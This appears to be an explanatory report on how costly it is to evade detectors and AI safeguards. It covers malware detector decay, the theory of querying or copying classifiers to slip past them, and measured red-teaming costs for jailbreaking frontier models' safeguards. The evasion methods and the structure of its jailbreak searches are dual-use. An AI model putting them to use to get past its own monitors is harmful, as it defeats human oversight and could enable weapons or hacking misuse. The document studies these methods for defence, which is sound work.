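A defender can slow the decline by having experts label some new apps each month and retraining the detector on them. Labelling 709 apps over the two years raised the first detector's average score from 0.58 to 0.71, more than half the gain from labelling all 71,988, which raised it to 0.82. A later version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained detectors may not stay consistent over time.

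The decline is steeper over a longer period. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four kinds of detector on the first two years. These are the averages for the detector that did best at the start.

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Innocent apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
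| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

False alarms fell as misses rose, so a company tracking only user complaints might have thought its detector was improving. Results varied widely from year to year within each period. Some of the decline came from deliberate evasion and some from Android updates and programmers' new habits, so it does not directly measure what attackers spent.

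Saul and colleagues compared a detector based on static features with one based on behaviour, using Windows malware from 2019 and 2020. They trained a conventional classifier on static features from the first month. For the behavioural detector, they had a language model read sandbox reports from the same month and write rules for detecting malicious behaviour, and they discarded any rule that flagged even one of 7,006 harmless files. The model also reviewed files that matched only a few rules.

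Averaged over the following twelve months, both detectors caught 93.6% of malware, and the static detector raised fewer false alarms (0.1% against 0.24%). But the static detector got much worse with time. In each of the first nine months, it missed less than 5% of malware from families it had trained on, and in the last two it missed about 15%. The behavioural detector's miss rate stayed between 3% and 7% all year.

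Three conventional classifiers trained on the same sandbox reports also declined, so watching behaviour was not enough by itself. Saul and colleagues suspect that such classifiers learn coincidences that a language model would recognise as meaningless. In one earlier collection of sandbox reports, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in reports on malware.

The language model's training data ran to January 2025 and may have included descriptions of the malware in the test. The researchers repeated the exercise with malware from 2026, and the rules caught 93.9% of it. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the rules' overall success, but both halves of the new sample came from the same year, so the exercise did not test how well the rules work on malware from later years.

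The language model was a poor detector when used on its own. It caught 96.2% of malware but flagged 8.8% of innocent files. In one case it treated a change to a computer's internet settings as a sign of malware, though 2.3% of innocent files made the same change. Combining the static classifier, the rules and the model's output by majority vote caught 96.4% of malware and flagged only 0.03% of innocent files. An attacker would usually have to evade two of the three to escape detection.

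### What Cohen proved

Even the best of these detectors makes mistakes, and Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that some mistakes are unavoidable. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs. Suppose a detector D could always classify any program correctly as a virus or harmless. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. D would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if classified as harmless and infects nothing if classified as a virus, so no such detector can exist.

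The proof doesn't establish how often a detector must be wrong. As Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, a detector could be right nearly all the time without contradicting the theorem. It could even catch every virus, as long as it also flags some innocent programs. The theorem also doesn't establish the cost of finding a program that a particular detector misjudges, which could range from a few cents to more than any attacker can afford.

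Cohen advised accepting some errors and raising an alarm when a program does something unusual too often. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep a virus below it, but the virus would then have to spread more slowly.

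## What does theory say about how cheap evasion must stay?

Cohen's theorem leaves open how much effort it takes to find a detector's mistakes. Later theorists worked this out for simpler monitors, starting with the linear filter. A linear filter multiplies the amount of each feature in a message by a weight, adds up the results, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Many early spam filters worked this way.

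### The cheapest feature

Suppose a message scores g points above the threshold. Changing feature i by one unit lowers the score by w_i, the feature's weight, and costs the evader c_i. Removing the whole excess through that feature takes g/w_i units and costs g·c_i/w_i, so c_i/w_i is the price of one point. An evader who removes some points through an expensive feature could save money by removing them through the cheapest one instead. The least cost of evasion is therefore

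E = g · (the smallest c_i/w_i)

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, use the same rule.

Suppose the excess is 4 points. Feature A has a weight of 2 and costs $1 a unit to change, so removing a point through A costs $0.50. Feature B has a weight of 1 and costs $10 a unit, so removing a point through B costs $10. The cheapest evasion uses A and costs $2. If the filter ignored A and the excess were still 4, evasion would cost $40.

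A defender might have good reason to include A, since it may help separate spam from ordinary mail in the data collected so far. The filter would then catch more of the existing spam, but spammers could evade it for a twentieth of the price. A more accurate filter therefore need not be more expensive to evade, which fits what Tong and colleagues found with their PDF detectors.

The defender can double the excess to 8 by lowering the threshold four points, but evasion through A would still cost only $4, and the filter would flag more innocent messages. The defender can also make each feature's weight proportional to its cost, here 1 for A and 10 for B, so that lowering the score by a point costs the same through either. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes several designs with a similar aim, which avoid giving any single feature too much weight. The evader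 can't change a conserved feature, like those in malicious PDFs, at any price, so it drops out of the calculation.

In practice, an evader can run out of easy features to change. A word is either in a message or not, so once the evader has dealt with the best word, they must move on to the next best. The number of changes needed then depends on how many heavily weighted words there are. Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. They then ran an automated search for the fewest word changes that would get a spam message through. The median was 23 changes for one filter and 10 for the other, which had more large weights. The test shows that two filters with the same false positive rate can differ more than twofold in the number of word changes needed to evade them. It doesn't show which filter was better at catching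 spam, because Lowd and Meek did not report how much each caught.

### Finding a cheap way past an unknown filter

The formula assumes the evader knows the weights. A spammer usually doesn't, but can open an account with the email provider, send test messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek asked how many tests it takes to find a message that gets through at close to the lowest cost. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues call this the near-optimal evasion problem in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). If the cheapest message that passes costs M, the evader wants one that costs no more than (1 + ε)·M. With M at $2 and ε at 0.1, the evader needs a passing message that costs at most $2.20.

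They count a search as efficient if the number of tests is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, D. Trying every combination of yes-or-no features takes 2^D tests, which is not polynomial and comes to about 10^301 with 1,000 features. If the number of tests always grew that fast, a defender could make evasion impractical just by adding features.

Nelson and colleagues proved that this barrier does not exist for a broad class of monitors, those for which either the flagged cases or the passing cases form a convex region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The class includes linear filters and detectors that flag anything too far from a central "normal" case. The theorem also requires that the evader's total cost be the sum of a separate cost for each feature.

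If the flagged region is convex and some change of total cost C gets a message out of it, then some change of cost C to a single feature will too. With D features, the evader can therefore check whether C is enough with 2D tests, one for raising and one for lowering each feature, and then narrow down the lowest sufficient cost by repeated halving. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives an upper limit of 2·D·L tests, where L is the number of halvings. Seven halvings narrow a thousandfold range of possible costs to within 10%, so a filter with 1,000 features takes at most 14,000 tests. The paper also proves that no method can always succeed with fewer than D tests. The discovery cost for these filters therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the defender spent only on adding features, the slope would be about 1.

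When the passing region is convex, the best method in the paper needs on the order of D⁵ tests for each halving. With 1,000 features, that is 10¹⁵ tests, which would take more than 30,000 years at a thousand tests a second. The theorem rules out only a number of tests that grows faster than any power of D, so a search can still be impractical. The theorem also doesn't limit M, the cost of the cheapest message that passes. If M is $1 million, the theorem only helps the evader find a passing message for $1.1 million.

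The theorem does not cover some monitors. Lowd and Meek describe a rule that blocks every message except two, where the evader knows one but would prefer the other. Finding the preferred one takes a lucky guess or an exponential number of tries, because each blocked message gives almost no clue about which message would pass.

The theorem also depends on assumptions that favor the evader. The monitor has to stay fixed throughout the search, though a real provider may retrain it. Tests are free and unlimited. The evader knows which features the monitor uses, knows the cost of each change, and can test any combination of features, though turning a list of feature values back into a working email may be difficult. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and defend the assumptions as a way to study the worst case.

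Lowd and Meek's experiment gives an idea of how much free tests help an evader. When the search could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median run took 261,000 tests against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took about 25,000 and 10,000 tests, but the messages it found needed more changes, 34 and 12 instead of 23 and 10. An evader can thus use far fewer tests by accepting more changes to each message, and would want to if the provider limited or charged for attempts. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second in which the search never got started.

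### Copying the monitor

An evader who cannot send many test messages may still be able to watch the monitor's decisions on other people's messages. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an evader can efficiently learn the same rule by observing its decisions.

The defender starts with a family of possible rules, such as all linear filters, and uses labelled examples to find the one that best separates good cases from bad. Even the best rule in the family may make mistakes, since the real distinction may be too complicated for any of them. The evader collects cases labelled with the monitor's decisions and runs the same learning method on the same family. The evader's problem is easier, because the monitor's rule certainly belongs to the family. Vorobeychik and Li tested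 the idea on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with two learning methods. They call a good learning algorithm a double-edged sword, because the more effective method produced the filter that was easier to copy.

They conclude that reverse engineering is easy in practice. But a good copy may not make evasion easy, because the theorem guarantees only that the copy agrees with the monitor on nearly all ordinary cases, and an evader may need an unusual one. A copy of Lowd and Meek's rule that blocks all but two messages could block everything and almost always be right, yet it would be useless to a spammer. Copying is more dangerous when a monitor has broad blind spots, because the evader can look for them in the copy without sending the provider anything.

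A defender can make copying harder by using two monitors and choosing between them at random for each case. If they disagree on a share Δ of cases and the defender tosses a fair coin, even the best copy is wrong on a share Δ/2. Suppose the evader designs a message to get past one of them. It passes whenever the coin picks that monitor. When the coin picks the other, Vorobeychik and Li assume that it passes with probability 1 − Δ. The overall chance of success is

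½ + ½·(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ/2

Two monitors can disagree only where at least one is wrong. If each is wrong on 2% of cases, Δ is at most 4% and the message gets through at least 98% of the time. If each is wrong on 20%, they could disagree on as many as 40% of cases, which would lower the evader's chance to 80%. More accurate monitors can therefore do worse against this kind of attack, because they disagree less. In Vorobeychik and Li's experiments, randomising likewise helped less as the defender trained on more data. But they find that against spam and other attacks not aimed at a particular weakness, the defender should usually just use the more accurate monitor.

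Randomising between two monitors increases the work of an evader who can retry freely by a small constant factor at most. A success rate of 80% means 1.25 tries on average, and even two monitors that disagreed on every case would only double the number of tries. An evader who finds a message that gets past both monitors doesn't need to retry.

### Moving the boundary

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that people change their behaviour only if the gain is greater than the cost, whereas we have so far assumed that the evader will evade regardless. Its opening example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, the defender publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether to change to satisfy it. The defender chooses the rule that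 will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

The defender can often solve this by moving the boundary. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), applicants deserve to be accepted if their true score is 50 or more. If acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to two points, the defender can set the pass mark at 52. Applicants with a true score of 50 or 51 then raise it and pass, while those below 50 don't try, so every decision is correct.

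The same calculation works for the linear filter. An evader who gains $20 from a success will pay $0.50 a point to remove up to 40 points through feature A, so the defender has to lower the threshold by 40 points to stop everyone who was above it before. If only feature B counted, at $10 a point, lowering the threshold by 2 points would be enough. The defender has to lower the threshold further when features are cheaper to change or evaders have more to gain.

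A stricter rule also makes honest people work harder to pass. In the example, an applicant with a true score of 50 already deserved to pass but now has to gain two more points. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average effort deserving people would need to be accepted. They prove that, if better outcomes always take more effort to reach, any rule that is more accurate against strategic people than the rule that would be best if nobody acted strategically also imposes a higher burden. The defender can choose a compromise, such as a pass mark of 51, which lets in some undeserving applicants but requires less effort from deserving ones. The burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap widens as the defender's accuracy improves.

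The theorem assumes that honest people can respond to the rule as skilfully as evaders do. But people who send ordinary email seldom know that a filter is about to block them, so they don't adjust. Much of a spam filter's burden on them would therefore be a higher false positive rate.

To choose the best boundary, the defender has to know what each change costs the evader. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for choosing it when costs are what they call separable. Each possible message then has its own cost, and changing one message into another costs the difference, or nothing if the new message has a lower cost. When these costs are also linear, the best filter weights each feature in proportion to its cost. The same remedy removed the bargain between A and B.

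They tried the method on 7,076 reviews and tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They made rough guesses about how much each change to a post would hurt a spammer, assuming, for example, that removing a web link hurt ten times as much as a comparable increase in the number of words. Their filter was more accurate than a standard one once simulated spammers gamed the filters even a little, and it stayed ahead when the guesses were somewhat wrong. But they didn't test how real spammers would respond to the filter.

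If costs are separable, then for any two messages, changing at least one into the other must be free. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises this as unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues prove that without some restriction on costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally best rule, roughly one that no small change would improve, can be hard to find. The defender may not need the best rule. But the evader has an efficient method with a guarantee against convex monitors, and the defender has no comparable guarantee when costs are complicated.

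Hardt and colleagues hoped to design rules that work even when everyone knows them, since secrets leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, compared secrecy with randomising. Using data on card fraud, loans and house prices, they simulated people responding to decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. At first, a secret tree did at least as well as a publicly known random mixture of two trees. On the fraud data, the secret tree lost this advantage once people had pooled about 100 of its decisions. The random mixture kept its advantage because people who know both trees still can't tell which one will judge the next case.

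The mixture was at most 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree, depending on the data. It helped only when changes were moderately difficult. When they were very difficult nobody made them, and when they were very easy people could satisfy both trees at once. Mixing more than two trees added little. The model also gives each person only one decision. Someone who could keep applying without penalty would eventually draw the easier tree.

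### Where theory gives a wall

For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the answer, however hard an evader searches for one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this for image recognition. Its method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change to the original picture below a certain size can overturn it, and the margin determines that size.

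More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate, even when nobody is attacking it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) tabulates results for this method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Each figure is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a guarantee that holds for changes up to the stated size.

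| Noise level | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The same paper reports much better results with adversarial training, but the guaranteed share still falls as the radius grows. The radius is also small in everyday terms. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of 0.5 spread evenly over every colour value would alter each by about a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

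The guarantee rules out evasion within its radius, but beyond that an evader can still search for an input that works. It is useful only if the defender can measure how far the evader might move and knows that the distance is small. This is a reasonable assumption when someone wants to alter a photograph without anyone noticing, because the changes have to be small. But a spammer can rewrite a whole message and still sell the same pills, and an AI agent can often reach a forbidden goal through a completely different series of actions. For open-ended behaviour, there is no agreed measure of distance that keeps all the harmful versions close together.

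Cryptographic verification doesn't need a distance. A receiver who checks a message's secret-key tag accepts only the correct tag, and a forger who guesses wrong learns almost nothing about the right one. The check resembles Lowd and Meek's rule that blocks all but two messages, because hardly any attempts pass and failures give no useful clues. Copying doesn't help much either, because the defender chose the key at random, so the evader can't recover it by running the defender's learning method on past decisions.

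This protection requires an exact test of validity, a secret that honest senders have and evaders lack, and a rule of rejecting whatever fails the test. A spam filter has none of these. It has to accept messages from senders who share no key with it, in wordings it has never seen, and nobody can write down exactly which messages are harmful. A company can get closer to the cryptographic case by running only programs digitally signed by an approved maker. The signature proves where a program came from and that nobody has altered it since, but someone still has to judge whether the program is safe.

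*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters with less computing power than the AI model they guard cannot in general be relied on to block everything harmful.

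## Did each generation of moderation and AI safeguards cost more to get past?

No theorem establishes how much effort or money it takes to get harmful text past a real filter, so this has to be measured. Websites have filtered what people post since the 1990s, and AI companies now run similar filters to stop their models from helping anyone build weapons or break into computers.

### From word lists to written policies

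The first automatic moderators compared each post with a list of banned words. This takes little computing power, but it can't distinguish an insult from a complaint about one, and it can block innocent text. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, an English town, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. People could get past the list by misspelling a banned word. Like a malware detector that checks file fingerprints, a word list relies on something an evader can change with almost no effort.

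In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned from comments that people had rated, so it could recognise an insult that contained no banned word. But researchers at the University of Washington soon showed that small misspellings, an old trick for getting past moderation, could lower the score of a highly toxic phrase to that of a harmless one.

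More recent filters start from a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy, called a constitution, lists kinds of content to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and to allow, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers of each kind. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and disguised versions of these examples so that the filters also learn from altered text. To block something new, Anthropic can rewrite the policy and generate new examples.

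Anthropic trained two classifiers this way to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. One checks the user's message, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The worst kind of jailbreak is a universal one, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in some subject. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use for making a weapon, because the process takes many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

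Anthropic reports that in an automated test on chemical weapons, its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data from 86% to 4.4%. If attackers could keep retrying with the same chance of success each time, they would need an average of about 23 tries per success, up from about 1.2. The classifiers also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and use 23.7% more computation.

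### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

An automated test can only repeat attacks that somebody has already thought of, so Anthropic also had people attack an early version. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent over 3,000 hours on it. No valid report obtained all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The researchers traced one apparent success to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a moment after the classifier flagged it.

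But that early version refused far more innocent requests than the later one. The 0.38% was measured on different classifiers from the ones tested for 3,000 hours, so neither experiment showed that a single filter could be both that hard to get past and that unlikely to refuse innocent requests. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty programme against the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

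In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found further weaknesses, which arose because the old filters checked answers without the questions. They built three successors. The first, an exchange classifier, checks each answer together with its question and took 50% more computation than the old pair. The second adds a smaller classifier that needs less computation, screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the exchange classifier, much as Claude Code's classifier does with risky commands.

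The third system, built for everyday use, replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe. As Claude writes, it computes large sets of numbers that represent the conversation so far, and the probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, on a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The probe escalates around 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the final decision combines their scores in nearly equal parts. The two make fairly different mistakes, so together they catch more than two ordinary classifiers do.

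Paid testers attacked the old system and all three new ones. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Per million attempts | Computation (old = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
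| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system yielded vulnerabilities at about a quarter of the old rate, used one twenty-ninth of the computation, and refused less ordinary traffic, so the improvement can't have come from blocking more readily. It seems to have come from a better design that gave more protection with less computation. But nobody varied the amount of computation within a single design, so the figures don't show how much protection more computation would add.

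The counts are small, however. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers also attacked different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

The hours each attack took are harder to interpret. Four of the attacks on the old pair answered all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own account. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours and the single one in the newest system took 30, but none of those six attacks answered every question in comparable detail. Outside the paid programme, experts did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

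A successful tester's hours also exclude the time spent by everyone who failed. Together, the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one vulnerability. An attacker can't know in advance whether they would be the one to succeed in 30 hours, so they should expect to need closer to 1,736.

### Hours to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoids that problem by timing a team that has so far always succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about misusing biology. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public method on the first model, but more than seven hours and a new method on the second. The two attacks worked about equally well.

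The rise is roughly fortyfold, but from a low base. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI staff below the senior leaders earn up to about $195,000 a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under $100 an hour, so the labour cost rose from about $16 to about $700. These figures exclude the team's software and years of practice, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

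Biology is also among the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team (its professional attackers), reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varies between companies. In biology tests of two recent models, one took about 30 minutes and the other about five hours.

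This is partly because companies often build an extra monitor for one subject and rely on the model's general training for the rest. AISI also suggests that some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate activities, so a company can block them aggressively without stopping many innocent users. Models with published weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are the hardest to protect, because anyone running a copy can switch off the monitors and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls.

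By May 2026, safeguards outside biology also took hours to break. AISI needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had provided for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Hacking questions are harder to police than questions about dangerous pathogens because security staff ask many of the same things for good reasons, so six hours may be a greater achievement there than in biology, though it is still less than a working day. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

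### How much a model's own ability helps

In a test by AISI, models' general capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted misuse. AISI used attacks collected in a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company. It compared each model's resistance to the attacks with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult, doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The R² was 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

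A straight-line fit using GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in models' robustness (an R² of just under 0.1). If someone's guesses of each model's robustness were typically off by 10 points, knowing the GPQA scores would reduce the typical error only to about 9.5.

Davies says the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, though he calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. He and AISI attribute most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' investment in separate classifiers, training against attacks, and searching for jailbreaks to fix.

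The R² alone is weak support for that claim. A low value means that the points are scattered, and capability could still have a real effect that is hard to see because companies differ so much in their safety work. Only controlled experiments, in which models differ in size and little else, can separate the effect of capability from the effect of safety work. Davies's comparison within a single model is better evidence. The model took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other subjects, but its general ability was the same in both cases, so ability can't explain the thirtyfold difference.

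The R² also describes the model under attack, while much of the protection comes from the monitors around it. AISI warns that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that its monitor can't. The theoretical limit on filters weaker than the models they guard suggests the same risk.

### Dollars to break a model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has tried to measure how much money it costs to get past AI safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations on the flagship models of four companies, in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

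The researchers tested in rounds to save money. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject. They also had an experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations by hand.

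| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total of about $3,700. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject. But the technical report counts a jailbreak once it is universal in any one subject, and the random search found none for Grok in biology. For cyber threats alone, the announcement gives Grok's cost as $24.

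An average over 63 successes is a little artificial, since an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to work through the combinations one at a time and stop at the first success. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The attacker in this estimate tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on 103 requests to be reasonably sure they are reliable. The estimated cost is also higher when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. Excluding biology, the estimates range from $102 to $206 per subject for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

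An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, roughly five to eleven times as much as with the test, to get past the same safeguards. The cost found with any one search method is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of evasion, and here the true cost is probably well below it. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time against Grok and 46% of the time against Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% for random ones. A skilled attacker would need fewer attempts, although the price doesn't include the expert's time.

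The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, because no combination worked and the researchers could not divide the cost by the number of successes. They instead used the statistical rule that a search that should on average turn up three successes has only about a 5% chance of turning up none. Calculating the cost as though there had been three successes gave $14,200. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations of this kind, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much, but they cannot put an upper limit on the cost.

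This floor depends on how many combinations the researchers tried. If they had tried ten times as many without success, it would have been about ten times as high, with no change in the models. It also can't show which of the two models is stronger.

More importantly, it is a lower bound for only one way of searching for jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had developed one in about six hours, or about $600 of labour at the institute's top rate. OpenAI had changed the safeguards after AISI's test, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a model could pass the leaderboard's test even if a skilled team could jailbreak it in an afternoon.

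The leaderboard allows a direct comparison between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but in each of the other four subjects the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and the random search found more overall. The previous versions of Claude and GPT had already resisted everything, so this test can't show whether the newer ones are better.

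Biology was also the only subject in which the random search found nothing that worked against any of the four models. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful biology requests, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model began to answer. Gemini's system blocked less than 3% in every other subject. This fits AISI's view that the difference came from targeted work. But screening requests in advance can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the chemical attacks. Its system blocked less than 3% of undisguised chemical requests, and most of the refusals came from the model itself.

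Claude Fable 5's system blocked every undisguised harmful request in all five subjects. The leaderboard doesn't measure how often each model refuses innocent requests, so it doesn't show whether the system is very good at recognising harmful ones or has a lower threshold, which may also block a lot of legitimate chemistry and security work.

Its counts have some error too. The automatic graders missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. The researchers also didn't test whether the harmful answers were correct. Neither problem is likely to change the ranking, given a gap of 63 to zero.

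### What the measures leave out

When AISI reports that a model took seven hours to break, that time depends on the testers' skill as well as the model's safeguards. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has come up with more sophisticated attacks. Published times could therefore stay flat while safeguards improved a great deal. If the team became twice as fast between 2025 and 2026, six hours in 2026 would represent as much protection as twelve hours the year before.

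A fixed set of attacks, like FAR.AI's, avoids that problem, but developers can train against it, and a detector that withstands familiar attacks may fail against new ones, as Tong and colleagues found with malicious PDFs. The same doubt applies to companies' own scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an evader would need an average of about 12 tries per success instead of 2.4. OpenAI credits new training techniques and reports in its system card that internal and external testers also found Astra much more robust. But how robust a model appears depends heavily on who chose the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol let through 41% of the requests in OpenAI's test, yet it is one of the two models that nobody at FAR.AI could break.

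Computation might be a steadier measure of an attack's difficulty than hours or success rates. *Risk Under Pressure*, a paper from June 2026, argues that success rates after a fixed number of tries don't account for some attacks taking vastly more computation than others. It proposes plotting the attacker's chance of success against the computation used. By that measure, alignment training did not consistently increase the computation needed to attack a model, and the amount needed varied with the type of harm.

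All of these figures measure what it takes to find a jailbreak. Reusing a universal jailbreak costs about as much as sending another message, so a $700 method that works 10,000 times is cheaper per use than a $58 method that works 100 times. AISI's hours and FAR.AI's dollars also don't measure how quickly a company finds and fixes weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

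An evader may also get worse answers each time they use a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the hardest part of GPQA. It answered 74% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Someone who can't check the answers would be taking a serious risk with either jailbreak. The loss of accuracy varies a lot, though, and may be shrinking. The jailbreaks that AISI finds give answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, and Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

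The largest gap in the evidence is on the defender's side, because companies publish very little about what they spend on safeguards. OpenAI reports that its automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. That figure covers one part of one company's spending on one generation of models, so it can't show how spending changed between generations.

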